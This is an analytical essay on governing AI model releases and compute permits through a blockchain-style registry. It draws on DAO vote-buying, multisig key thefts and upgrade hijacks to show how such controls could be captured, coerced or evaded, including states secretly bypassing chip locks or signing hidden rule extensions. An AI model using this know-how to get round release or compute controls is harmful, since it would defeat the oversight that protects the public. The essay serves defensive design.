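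Most independent voters would struggle to tell whether a model's testers had tried hard enough to get dangerous answers from it. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large number of voters can make up for individual mistakes if they vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That falls to about 16% if each has only a 45% chance, perhaps because the developer's summary misled them. Herding makes things worse because the voters are no longer independent.

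The registry also couldn't show voters some of the most important evidence. A report might describe how testers got a model to help design a virus, or list software flaws that nobody has fixed. Sending it to thousands of anonymous token holders would amount to publishing it. Voters would have to rely on a summary, and its author would have a lot of influence over the result.

Buterin has suggested using zero-knowledge proofs to protect privacy and AI to reduce voters' workload. A proof could show that a model scored below a limit on a secret test, but not that the test was any good. An AI assistant could read a long report for a voter, but the assistant might run on a model made by the company seeking approval.

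### Would another voting rule work better?

**One person, one vote** would stop rich holders from outvoting everyone else, but it depends on identity checks. Goldfinch, a lending service, checks holders' identities when they want to vote, and holders have registered only 0.43% of its tokens. Nexus Mutual, which offers a form of insurance, checks people before they can hold tokens at all, and its figure is 72%. Checking people when they join therefore seems better. The obvious attack is to rent identities, since a Dark DAO can control an identity credential as easily as a wallet, and most people would have as little financial reason as Alice to refuse.

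Quadratic voting counts the square root of each person's tokens, so someone with 256 tokens has 16 votes. A large holder can get around this by spreading the tokens evenly over *k* accounts, which multiplies their votes by √*k*. Identity checks make this harder but not impossible. In Austgen and colleagues' example, the holder lends four tokens to each of 63 people and keeps four. Each of the 64 accounts then has two votes, for a total of 128, eight times the original 16. A Dark DAO ensures that the 63 people vote as directed and return the tokens.

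**Elected experts** could understand the evidence and get clearance to read it. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO each elect a seven-member council for six months, but anyone can stand and nobody checks the candidates' qualifications. An AI registry could restrict candidates to people with experience of testing models. An attacker would then target the election, since winning four seats would give them control of every decision for six months. Austgen and colleagues note that a Dark DAO could pay voters only if the chosen candidate won. A developer could also wait until after the election and offer council members well-paid jobs, which would be hard to distinguish from normal hiring. In both DAOs, the outgoing members have to hand over the council's multisig, so a council that lost an election could refuse to give up control.

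**Randomly chosen panels** have no election to buy. The registry could draw nine people from a large pool, show them the confidential evidence and let them question experts for a week. An attacker would have to fill the pool with allies, rig the draw or bribe the panelists once their names were known. If an attacker controlled 10% of the pool, the chance of getting at least five of the nine seats would be about 1 in 1,100. At 30% it would be about 1 in 10, and a developer with that share who could resubmit the same model to new panels would have a better than even chance of getting a majority within seven attempts. The registry would therefore need to limit resubmissions, and should probably keep the panelists' names secret until they had decided.

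## What happens when upgrade keys are captured?

Someone with a registry's upgrade key could replace the program that counts its panelists' votes, even if the registry chose the panelists at random and kept their names secret.

### How does an upgradeable contract work?

Code on Ethereum normally can't change once a developer has put it there. Developers who want to fix mistakes later therefore split an application in two. A *proxy* contract has a fixed address and stores the records, while a separate *logic contract* contains the instructions. If the example registry worked this way, a cloud provider would check a model as follows:

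1. The provider asks the proxy whether a weight hash has a release authorisation.
2. The proxy looks up the address of the current logic contract.
3. The proxy runs that contract's instructions on its own records.
4. The proxy returns the answer.

The holder of the upgrade key can change the address in step 2. The provider keeps using the same proxy and won't notice the change unless it watches for it. The new instructions could approve every hash, give one account all the votes or stop issuing compute permits.

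A single developer or a multisig may hold the upgrade key. A DAO can also give the key to its own voting contract, so that only a successful vote can trigger an upgrade. This protects members from a dishonest developer, but anyone who wins one vote can rewrite the rules for all later votes.

Counts of upgradeable contracts vary a lot, mainly because so many contracts are copies. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classifies 3% of 44 million contracts, or about 1.3 million, as upgradeable proxies. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) covers 60 million contracts but counts identical ones only once and leaves out those that other contracts mass-produced. It counts 43,650 upgradeable proxies, which held more than 736,000 ETH, worth well over $1 billion at the time. According to *UPC Sentinel* (2025), developers deployed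 upgradeable proxies at an accelerating rate between 2020 and 2022.

Few key holders ever use this power. Of 32,186 proxies in *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024), only 583 (1.81%) had ever switched to new code. Many of the others probably have no upgrade function. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the proxy uses it examined only forward calls, apparently to save the cost of deploying the same code again. An upgrade key that has gone unused for years gives a thief as much power as a new one, and its holders may have become careless with it.

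### Stealing the signers' keys

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its video game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a *bridge*, which held their deposits on Ethereum and released them when five of nine validators signed. The multisig in the example registry also requires five of nine signatures. Ronin's keys approved withdrawals, not upgrades, but a thief could collect the signatures for an upgrade in the same way.

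On 23 March 2022 an attacker stole 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million units of a dollar-backed token from Ronin, using signatures from five of its nine validators. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, explains how the attacker got them. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, and the attacker got their signatures by tricking one employee and breaking into the company's systems. The fifth came from a validator run by the Axie DAO. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO had allowed the company to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the attacker was able to use it. Sky Mavis didn't discover the theft for six days because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals.

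The bridge appeared to need five validators to agree, but a break-in at one company was enough. Ronin considered the vulnerability fixed once it had added validators, and planned to go from nine to 21 within three months and eventually to over 100. Adding validators helps only if other organisations run them. If Sky Mavis had run 11 of 21 and a simple majority could release money, the attacker would still have needed to break into only one company.

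Even splitting a key among many holders may not protect it. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a service that divided its signing key among 150 validators, 100 of whom had to take part in each signature. The thief's transaction still carried a valid signature. Chainflip said it knew how the key was exposed, but it had not published an explanation. It seems unlikely that someone broke into 100 validators separately, so the cause was probably a flaw that affected many of them at once.

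### Showing the signers a false transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a *cold wallet*, whose keys stay offline. Several employees had to approve each transfer with their own hardware devices through Safe{Wallet}, a popular multisig service. On 21 February 2025 they approved a transaction that looked legitimate, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion.

BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) explains that the attacker compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the service's web page. The page showed Bybit's employees the transaction they expected, but sent their devices an instruction to replace the wallet's code with code that gave the attacker full control. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to sign. The attacker didn't need to steal their keys or bribe them, because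 they all relied on the same page to find out what they were signing. Their hardware devices gave them a chance to catch the change, but such devices often display a complicated instruction as a string of characters that few people can interpret.

A multisig wallet is a program, and Bybit's was upgradeable. When the signers approved one bad instruction, they lost the power to refuse later ones.

### Changing the code after the vote

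Tornado Cash's token holders controlled upgrades by voting. On 20 May 2023 they approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as one they had passed before, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. But the proposer had added a function that could delete the approved code, and after the vote used it to put different code at the same address. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* calls this "effectively a bait and switch".

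The new code gave the attacker more than a million fake votes, enough to control the DAO. Estimates of the loss range from about $1 million (Fortune, 2023) to about $2.2 million (Halborn). The attacker later proposed to undo the change and handed control back. The other holders had no obvious way to force this, because the attacker could outvote them.

A careful voter could have spotted the extra function by reading the code, but could not have read the code that eventually ran, because the attacker had not yet put it there. Ethereum closed this route in 2024 by restricting contracts' ability to delete themselves. A proposal can still depend on another contract that its owner can upgrade after the vote.

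### What did the attacks of 2026 add?

On 29 October 2026, attackers compromised Binance's signing system and took about $6.3 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, said that they had probably got in through an engineer's laptop and submitted withdrawals from inside the company's systems. Binance had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI attributes the theft to North Korea, which denies it.

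An exchange can't have a committee approve every withdrawal, so its software signs them automatically. The attackers only needed to get their requests to that software. The example registry would have a similar weakness if a contract or server issued weekly compute permits under a standing rule, because anyone who could insert a request would receive a valid permit.

According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), one of the signatures put Binance's main Ethereum wallet under the control of a program the attackers had written. Less than four minutes later, the program moved about $2.5 billion in one transaction. Changing keys does not undo this kind of delegation, which lasts until the same wallet key signs a cancellation.

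*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance traced the campaign to June, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance detected the software and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned a good deal about the engineer and their teammates.

Drift, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, is the closest case of 2026 to a captured upgrade key. It lost about $280 million on 1 April, according to Fortune (2026). Any two of the five people on its Security Council could transfer control of the platform, and BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature* notes that there was no timelock. BlockSec concludes that the attacker got two members to sign the transfer in advance, either by phishing or by misleading them about what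 they were signing. The signatures used a Solana feature that keeps them from expiring, so the attacker could save them for later.

Drift changed the council's membership while the attacker was preparing. But according to Blockaid, a company that sells protection against such attacks, the attacker had enough signatures for the new council by 30 March. The takeover took less than a minute.

### How much do extra keys help?

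Suppose each key in a *k*-of-*n* multisig has a chance *p* of falling to an attacker, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker gets at least *k* of them is

*P* = Σ<sub>*i*=*k*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. For a 3-of-5 multisig with *p* = 0.1, the chance of losing exactly three keys is 0.0081, exactly four 0.00045 and all five 0.00001. The total is about 0.0086, so the multisig is nearly 12 times as safe as a single key.

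Now suppose that all five people use the same signing tool, and that an attacker has a 0.05 chance of corrupting it and deceiving everyone, as at Bybit. The chance of losing control becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the tool. The table extends the calculation to other arrangements. If each signer has a separate tool, each tool has its own 5% chance of failing, and a signer is lost if either the key or the tool fails.

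| Arrangement | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| 2-of-5, no tool failures | 8.1% |
| 3-of-5, no tool failures | 0.86% |
| 3-of-5, one shared tool | 5.8% |
| 5-of-9, one shared tool | 5.1% |
| 3-of-5, separate tools | 2.4% |
| 5-of-9, separate tools | 0.5% |

Going from five keys to nine barely reduces the risk when all signers share a tool, but cuts it by about four-fifths when they use separate tools. So it makes sense to give signers separate tools before adding more signers. Drift's threshold of two was weak even without a shared tool.

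These figures are probably too optimistic, because attackers don't pick keys at random. Someone who has two of the three keys they need will work especially hard on the third. At Ronin, the attacker needed only to break into Sky Mavis. If that had a 10% chance of success, the risk was over 100 times the roughly 0.09% that the formula would have given for nine independent keys.

### What would the signers of an AI release see?

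Bybit's employees could in principle have decoded the instruction on their devices, but a signer in the example registry would see a 64-character weight hash and could learn nothing about the model from it. A corrupted tool could display the hash of a model that had passed its tests while the device signed the hash of another. It could also keep the hash the same but change the permission from offering access through a service to publishing the weights.

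A signer could catch a substituted hash by comparing it with the one in the evaluators' report, as long as the report had arrived by some other route. The comparison wouldn't help if the developer had given the evaluators a different model from the one it meant to release and had also supplied the hash printed in their report. Every screen would then display the hash correctly, and the signers would still approve a model that the evaluators hadn't tested.

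A false authorisation might also be harder to notice than a theft. Sky Mavis took six days to discover that a huge sum was missing, and a false entry among hundreds of genuine ones would not leave any account short. A false authorisation would also be harder to put right. Binance and its partners froze about $3 billion of the stolen money by the next day, but they could not have frozen copies of published weights.

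A captured upgrade key would be most dangerous where enforcement points obey the registry automatically. A cloud provider's staff might question a surprising authorisation for a famous model, but a chip would check only the signature. A hostile state might instead use the key to block other countries' models by installing a program that issued no permits. This would work unless the other members restored the old program before the current permits expired.

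The states, laboratories and evaluators that held the keys might be less independent than they looked, because they could easily buy the same brand of hardware device, rent servers from the same cloud company and use the same AI coding tools. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* describes thefts from more than 300 devices made by Ledger, a leading manufacturer. Ledger said the devices appeared to have come through a single reseller. Researchers who took some apart found an extra chip and antenna that sent the owner's secret to the thief over a mobile network. If five organisations had ordered their devices from that reseller, the same tampering could have exposed all five keys.

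### What if a government tells the signers to sign?

Someone could also force the signers to approve an entry. Criminals already target people who control large amounts of cryptocurrency. In February 2026, for example, three masked people tried to break into the home of the head of Binance France, according to *Security Concerns Rise Following Attempted Break-in at Binance France CEO's Residence* (Miller, 2026).

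Governments would be harder to resist because they can use the law. Anthropic objected to the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but obeyed it. A government could also order a company's signer to approve a model that its military wanted, or to withhold approval from a foreign competitor, even if the keys and software worked perfectly. It could forbid the signer to tell anyone.

If approval requires *k* of *n* signatures, a government that can coerce *c* signers can force an approval when *c* ≥ *k* and block one when *c* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1. In the example registry's 5-of-9 multisig, either takes five signers. If the requirement were raised to seven signatures, a government would need seven signers to force an approval but only three to block one. This might be acceptable if forced releases are the main concern, but the same rule would let three signers hold up weekly compute permits for everyone.

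The obvious precaution is to ensure that no government has power over enough signers to force a decision. This is hard because much of the expertise in frontier AI is in a few countries. A panel of the nine best-qualified people could easily include five who live in the United States or work for American companies. Checking citizenship isn't enough either, since a government can put pressure on someone through an employer or relatives at home. Allied governments might also act together.

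A registry could give its signers a duress code, like the one on some safes that opens the door but silently calls the police. This might work against thieves, but a government that had helped design the registry would know about the duress code and could demand the real one.

### Which remedies would help?

Rival countries could each supply part of the equipment, so that a secret flaw in one part would not be enough to compromise the whole. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest this for AI chips with the flexHEG device. Two blocs would each make a security processor to the same specification, and everything would pass through both. The device would lock if the outputs differed, as they would if either bloc exploited a backdoor in its own processor. The cost might rise from, say, 5% to 10% of the price of the AI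 chip, which they think would be tolerable.

Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose several nested enclosures from different blocs. The design also seems to let each bloc stop the other's chips, since a processor that deliberately gave the wrong output would lock the device. That risk may be worth accepting to prevent secret misuse, but states would need to agree on what to do if a bloc locked the other's devices this way.

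Existing commercial products would probably not be secure enough for rival states. Aarne and Petrie point out that chip makers hurry to release new products and that buyers are poorly equipped to judge their security. They prefer open designs that experts from each country have reviewed in detail, along with inspections of the finished devices. If inspectors thoroughly tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If only one device were compromised, they would have a 0.1% chance of catching it, and one may be enough to extract a powerful model.

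Signers' devices are easier to protect because there are few of them. A registry with nine signers could buy 50 devices from several shops and have experts dismantle 40 of them, chosen at random. It should also limit how many signers use any one product, preferably to two. A limit of four would keep a single flaw from reaching the threshold of five, but Ronin's attacker started with four signatures and soon obtained a fifth.

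Having independent parties recompute the hashes is probably the most useful remedy for the effort involved. At one gigabyte per second, a computer could hash a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes. Getting access to the weights is harder, because a developer would reasonably refuse to send them to nine outside organisations, any of which might leak them. Instead, two evaluators could use their own software to hash the files they had just tested, inside the developer's facility, and each send the result to the signers separately. For upgrades, every signer could rebuild the new program from its published source code and compare the result with what the device was about to sign.

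In the 3-of-5 example, suppose each signer who checks has an 80% chance of noticing a false transaction and would warn the others. An attacker who had corrupted the shared tool would need three signers to miss it, which has a 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%, chance of happening. The tool would then add only 0.04 percentage points to the total risk, bringing it back to about 0.9%. This is better than the 2.4% for separate tools, but the checks have to be separate too, because five people who compare their screens with the same web page have made only one check.

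Changing keys regularly, as Chainflip did every three days, limits how long a stolen one is useful, but the cases above suggest it is a weak defence on its own. Drift's new council members could be deceived like the old ones, and Binance could not have cancelled the attackers' delegation by changing keys alone. Ronin's problem was an old permission, which new keys might have left in place. A registry should therefore make every signature expire, perhaps after 48 hours, and keep a public list of everyone who can act on its behalf. Someone would have to review the list and remove permissions the registry no longer needs.

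Public notice before an upgrade takes effect would let people who don't use the signers' tools check the upgrade. At Bybit, an outsider with a correct copy of the transaction could have seen that it replaced the wallet's code. The notice would need to include the exact program, since Tornado Cash's voters had plenty of time to review a proposal whose description was misleading. The registry should also reject any upgrade that depends on code somebody can change later.

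Advance notice helps only if somebody reads it. Binance's attackers prepared for about 37 hours on public blockchains and rehearsed the takeover on their own wallets, apparently without anyone raising the alarm in time. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* recommends tools that watch for changes to a proxy's code or to the account that controls it. Such a tool could alert every member of a registry within seconds, but to stop the change they would also need a timelock and someone with the power to veto it.

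Professional auditors could also examine each upgrade. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK, told Fortune that auditing every proposal is expensive and slows a DAO down. Those drawbacks should matter less to an AI registry, which might upgrade its program only a few times a year. But auditors would need to look beyond the code, because Feichtinger and colleagues found that most real attacks on DAOs exploited human or economic weaknesses, whereas audits concentrated on software flaws. An audit of an AI registry should also check who employs the signers, where they live and which products they use.

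A registry could also do without an upgrade key. A contract that only records hashes and counts nine people's signatures can be short enough for experts to check thoroughly. If the contract proved faulty, the registry's members would have to deploy a new one and persuade every cloud provider and data centre to use it. No thief could steal the power to replace the contract in one go, but the registry would depend on those companies agreeing on which contract to follow.

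## Who can veto, delay or halt a decision?

A bought vote or a stolen key does much less damage if someone can stop the result before it takes effect. Public blockchains use delays, vetoes, emergency councils and, as a last resort, a shutdown of the whole ledger. The same powers also let a few people block legitimate decisions.

### What does a timelock achieve?

Of the 24 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study that vote on-chain, nine have no delay between a vote and its execution. The other 15 wait one to three days.

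In finance, a delay before a proposal takes effect is useful even if nobody can cancel the proposal, because customers who object can withdraw their money. People have no similar way to avoid the risks of a dangerous model that anyone can download. A delay before publication therefore helps mainly if somebody can cancel the release authorisation in time, although it also lets others prepare. For example, if a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, two weeks' notice would give companies a chance to use it on their own code first.

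A timelock also has to delay changes to itself. At Term Finance, the attacker's first instruction cut the delay to zero, so the theft could follow at once. A contract can prevent this by applying the old delay to any reduction.

### Vetoers and emergency councils

In 38 of the 48 DAOs, someone can cancel a proposal. Sometimes it is the proposer, who may have found a mistake, and sometimes it is a multisig with a standing veto. Aave has cancelled nine proposals that had already passed.

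Trusted parties have stopped several attempts to take over a DAO with bought tokens, but they did so by overriding a vote. At Venus, a lending service, most of the votes cast supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, and the vetoer cancelled it. That was probably the right decision, but the contract would also have let the vetoer cancel an honest majority's proposal.

Someone who stole a vetoer's key could only block releases, not make them, so the key is safer to hand out than an upgrade key. But if the vetoer can cancel votes on its own replacement, the members can't remove it against its will. Without that power, an attacker who buys a majority can replace the vetoer and then pass the proposal it would have blocked. A long delay on replacements, say 60 days, would at least give the members time to respond.

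A *security council* can act as well as cancel. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a council of 12, any nine of whom can change its core programs immediately. In April 2026 an attacker stole about $293 million through a bridge belonging to Kelp DAO, and some of the money reached Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council froze 30,766 ETH a few days later, in a single operation:

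1. It upgraded the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate a sender.
2. It used the function to send a transaction in the attacker's name, which moved the ETH to an address that only a further governance decision could unlock.
3. It restored the original contract.

Members who replied on the forum mostly approved of the freeze, but several asked what would stop the council from doing the same in a less clear case. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the power to impersonate people isn't limited to recovering stolen money. The council's power did not extend beyond Arbitrum, however. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the attackers moved another $1.5 million from Ethereum to Bitcoin after the freeze.

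The council had left the release of the money to Arbitrum's DAO, whose members voted 90.96% in favour of giving it to a recovery effort. According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), a court order had by then barred the DAO from moving the money, because people with old court judgments related to North Korea had a claim to it. yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan also ruled that a vote and transfer could go ahead, but that the freeze would follow the money to the recipient. Nine council members could freeze the money in one night, but they could not decide when the freeze ended. A council that suspended an AI model for a weekend might likewise be unable to control when the suspension ended, since a regulator or litigant could have reasons to prolong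 it.

### Neutron and the Cosmos Hub

In September 2026 a vote worth about $20,200 led to the shutdown of a much larger network. Neutron is a blockchain in the Cosmos family, a group of separate chains that can pass tokens to one another. It had been in maintenance mode since June, so few people were watching its votes.

The attacker submitted a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover", which looked like an experiment in letting AI help run the chain. It contained 11 commands to change who administered the contracts of two applications, Astroport and Drop. *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (Antipov, 2026) explains that Neutron's voters had authority over the applications' own multisig. One security firm valued the tokens that protected this authority at about $113,000, and the contracts held over $9 million.

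About an hour before voting closed, the attacker uploaded a program with a function named "withdraw_all". With 11 or 12 minutes left, the attacker bought and staked 31.62 million voting tokens. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) notes that the vote was expedited. The proposal passed, ten contracts switched to the attacker's program, and withdrawals began. The active part of the attack took about 24 minutes.

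A pause on Neutron trapped roughly half the money. Some had already reached the Cosmos Hub, the central chain in the Cosmos family. The companies that maintain the Hub's ledger, called validators, decided to stop the Hub as well, and it was down for 24 hours and 48 minutes. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) gives figures for where the money was by then.

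| Location | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Neutron | $5 million |
| The attacker's account on the Cosmos Hub | $2.2 million |
| Ethereum | $1.8 million |
| In transit through THORChain, an exchange network | $0.3 million |

The validators moved the ATOM, the Hub's token, from the attacker's account to a multisig controlled by a group of companies that run validators. White puts the amount at 1.73 million ATOM, but Antipov and Whale Alert give about 1.23 million. The lower figure fits the table better, since 1.23 million ATOM was worth about $2.2 million. The higher figure may include money recovered later.

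A one-day timelock might well have made all this unnecessary, because someone would have had a day to notice the request to give an AI experiment administrator rights over two financial applications.

### Was it a rescue or a seizure?

The tokens had come from Astroport's and Drop's contracts, and the validators took them to give them back. But they did so without the account owner's signature, a court order or a hearing, and every step of the attack had followed Neutron's voting rules. The Hub itself hadn't been hacked, according to its own announcement, but its validators judged a dispute on another chain and stopped everyone's payments for a day to enforce their decision.

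It seems fair to call it both. The trouble is that the method would work equally well against someone who had done nothing wrong. Arbitrum's council limited its own power somewhat by leaving the release of the money to a vote, while on the Hub a group of validators ended up holding the money.

Members of an AI registry could similarly cancel an authorisation that a developer had won under the rules. Most people would welcome this if the developer had bought the votes, but members could also cancel a competitor's authorisation and call it an emergency. They couldn't recover published weights, which others may already have copied. The validators could still freeze the remaining tokens after the attacker got $1.8 million out, because a token can be in only one place at a time.

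Stopping the whole ledger would be a poor way to stop an AI release, because existing authorisations would stand while compute permits ran out. Rewinding the ledger could be worse, because erasing a revocation would authorise a dangerous model again. After an attack on the Tectonic application, the validators of the Cronos blockchain discarded almost 11,000 blocks. According to The Defiant's *Cronos Restarts Chain by Rolling State Back to Before the Tectonic Exploit*, this erased the attacker's balances there along with nearly two hours of everybody else's transactions, but $6.29 million had already gone to Ethereum. An emergency power should therefore apply to a single registry entry.

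Restarting can also be slower than stopping. After an earlier standstill on Neutron, its founder, Avril Dutheil, told Blockworks that validators tend to care more about protecting their own stake than about helping a chain restart (*Cosmos governance considers penalizing validators for Neutron standstill*). In the forum discussion of a later Cosmos proposal, *Neutron and the Hub*, one participant called it a "meaningful failure" when validators have a working patch and still take 12 hours or more to resume. People who had suspended an AI service would have a similar reason to delay, since they would be blamed if they restored it and it hurt someone, but few people would blame them for waiting an extra week.

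### How many refusals block a decision?

Signers who refuse by choice, like those who are coerced, can block a *k*-of-*n* decision once there are *n* − *k* + 1 of them. In discussing votes between states, Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, a bloc needs 34 votes to block a decision, because a bloc of 33 leaves the other 67 able to pass it. On the Cosmos Hub, each block needs validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power, so validators with one-third can stop the chain.

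A signer who is ill or locked out of an account has the same effect as one who refuses. Suppose each signer has a 10% chance of being unavailable in any week, independently of the others.

| Signatures required for a weekly permit | Absences or refusals that block it | Weeks without a permit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 5.3% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.09% |

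Buterin's weekly scheme needs all three signatures, so if each signer signs on time in 90% of weeks, the chips would be idle in 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> of weeks, or about 14 weeks a year. Three well-funded international bodies could surely do better than 90%, for instance by keeping backup staff and signing several days early. The table is too optimistic in another respect, because a war or a large network failure could affect several signers at once.

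Longer permits would also help. If the bodies signed every week but each permit lasted four weeks, chips would stop only after four failures to sign in a row, and would be idle about 0.5% of the time. But a deliberate halt could then take up to four weeks to take effect. The bodies could send out a cancellation instead, but an operator might block the message from reaching its chips, whereas a permit expires without any message.

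### What happens when the rules themselves expire?

Aarne and Petrie have examined these problems in more detail than anyone else on the AI side. Their flexHEG devices follow rules delivered as software updates. In the basic version, every member of a small group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, must sign each update.

This is an *n*-of-*n* multisig. A DAO would be rash to keep its treasury in one, because a single lost key would lock the money forever. States might accept one because it protects each state from the others. A majority that could change the rules could slow down a type of chip that one rival relies on, or try to make a leading country share its technology. Smaller states could jointly hold one approver's position.

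Unanimity also favors whoever prefers what happens when approval fails. If new rules need every approver's consent, the approver least worried about AI decides how strict they can be. In the example registry, where a signature permits a release, unanimity would let the most worried signer block one.

Each flexHEG update would expire after a limited time, such as three months, and the device would then lock unless its owner had installed a newer one. Smart contracts don't need expiry dates, because an upgrade changes the shared program for everyone at once. FlexHEG rules would be on many separate chips, and without a deadline a state could leave its own chips on the old rules while its rivals adopted stricter ones.

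The deadline gives each approver leverage. Every device would lock if the approvers couldn't agree on the next update, so any one of them could demand almost anything for its signature. The most dangerous case is a state that has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign, which disables everybody else's. DAOs seldom have this problem, because a failed vote normally leaves the old program running. Indexed Finance came close when an attacker was about to take its treasury. Its token holders could have locked the treasury up, and the two sides bargained.

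Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority extend the current rules. With three approvers, one alone can no longer shut the system down, but two together still can, and they can make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might want a minority to have this sort of leverage, for example to secure a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

Extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all three approvers sign strict new rules, and two of them then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for a few of their own data centres. The chips there would have no way to detect that new rules existed. Blockchains have a related offence called *double-signing*, in which a validator signs two versions of the same block. Two validators did this on Neutron during an upgrade, apparently by accident. Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with ‘accidental’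 double-signing* explains that penalties weren't yet automatic, so the community had to decide whether to punish them. Other people had seen both signatures in that case, but a secret extension could go unnoticed because only the cheats' own chips would need to receive it.

Devices could report which rules they were running, but a state could claim that some had been lost in transit and move them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates, though they leave the details to further research. A simpler precaution is to make chips reject any extension without proof that it was published in a public log. Cheaters could still sign an extension, but the others would find out.

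A *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive fallback that applies when an update expires, can also make a deadlock less harmful. It would always allow small computations, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Lending services on public chains often have a similar mode in which customers can repay and withdraw but not borrow. A good fallback could keep hospitals' AI systems running while the approvers argued about training, but it would be very hard to build into early devices.

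The approvers could also adopt a *ratchet*, under which rules may only become looser. Making updates voluntary is one way to do this, since chip owners would install only those that give them more freedom. Uniswap works rather like this, because new versions of the exchange run alongside old ones and traders choose between them. A ratchet protects chip owners from abusive rules, but nobody could force them to fix a security flaw or add a restriction if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected. The rules would therefore have to start strict, perhaps after a serious accident, by banning all large computations and then allowing those shown to be safe. Even then, better algorithms could make computations below the original limit dangerous.

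### How long should a release wait?

Waiting is worthwhile if *qH* > *cT*, where *q* is the chance that the wait prevents a disaster, *H* is the harm avoided, *c* is the daily cost of waiting and *T* is the number of days. Suppose a two-week wait costs $2 million a day, or $28 million in all, and gives outside testers time to look for a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm. The wait is justified if the chance that they find the flaw in time is more than 0.28%.

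The calculation is different for a model that people use through a service, because the provider can cut off access. If the harm would reach only $100 million before the provider cut off access, *q* would have to exceed 28%. So a registry should probably impose a timelock on publication and let hosted access begin sooner.

It could also let any two of the nine multisig signers delay a publication, for example by 14 days. If each signer had a 10% chance of being under a rival's influence, the chance that at least two were would be 22.5%, so some holds would be dishonest. If each signer could join only one hold per model, there could be at most four holds, or 56 days of delay. A developer could accept that more easily than a permanent veto.

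Delay is much less attractive for a safety fix. Suppose people discover a way to make a deployed model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer retrains the model within a day, but the new weights have a new hash, and the token version of the registry needs ten days to authorise them. Until then, the developer must switch the service off or leave the flawed model running.

Public notice could make matters worse by alerting attackers to the flaw, a problem blockchain developers also face. The Cosmos Hub's validators stopped the chain again at the end of November 2026, this time to repair a vulnerability that nobody had yet exploited, according to CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026). An AI company could similarly switch off the affected feature until the fix was ready.

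A registry should never require a vote before an operator stops a service, restricts it or returns to an earlier authorised version. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o quickly partly because it needed nobody's permission. Retrained weights are harder to exempt from a vote, because a developer could describe a more capable model as a safety fix and nobody could tell from the hash. Two evaluators might authorise the new version provisionally for seven days, for hosted use only, while the full group of evaluators examined it.

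### Does silence mean permission or refusal?

In most DAOs, a proposal fails if too few people vote to reach a quorum. Lido and Frax also use votes in which a proposal passes unless enough people object. This suits routine business that few people would bother to vote on. Only approved parties may submit these proposals, since otherwise an attacker could keep submitting bad ones until people tired of objecting.

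When a registry votes on publishing weights, silence should count as refusal. If silence meant permission, an attacker would only need the objectors to be absent or inattentive, like the vetoer at Yuan Finance, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The strongest argument against this rule is that a lazy or captured registry could suppress open models by never voting on them, which would suit companies that sell access to closed ones. That abuse should be addressed with a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal.

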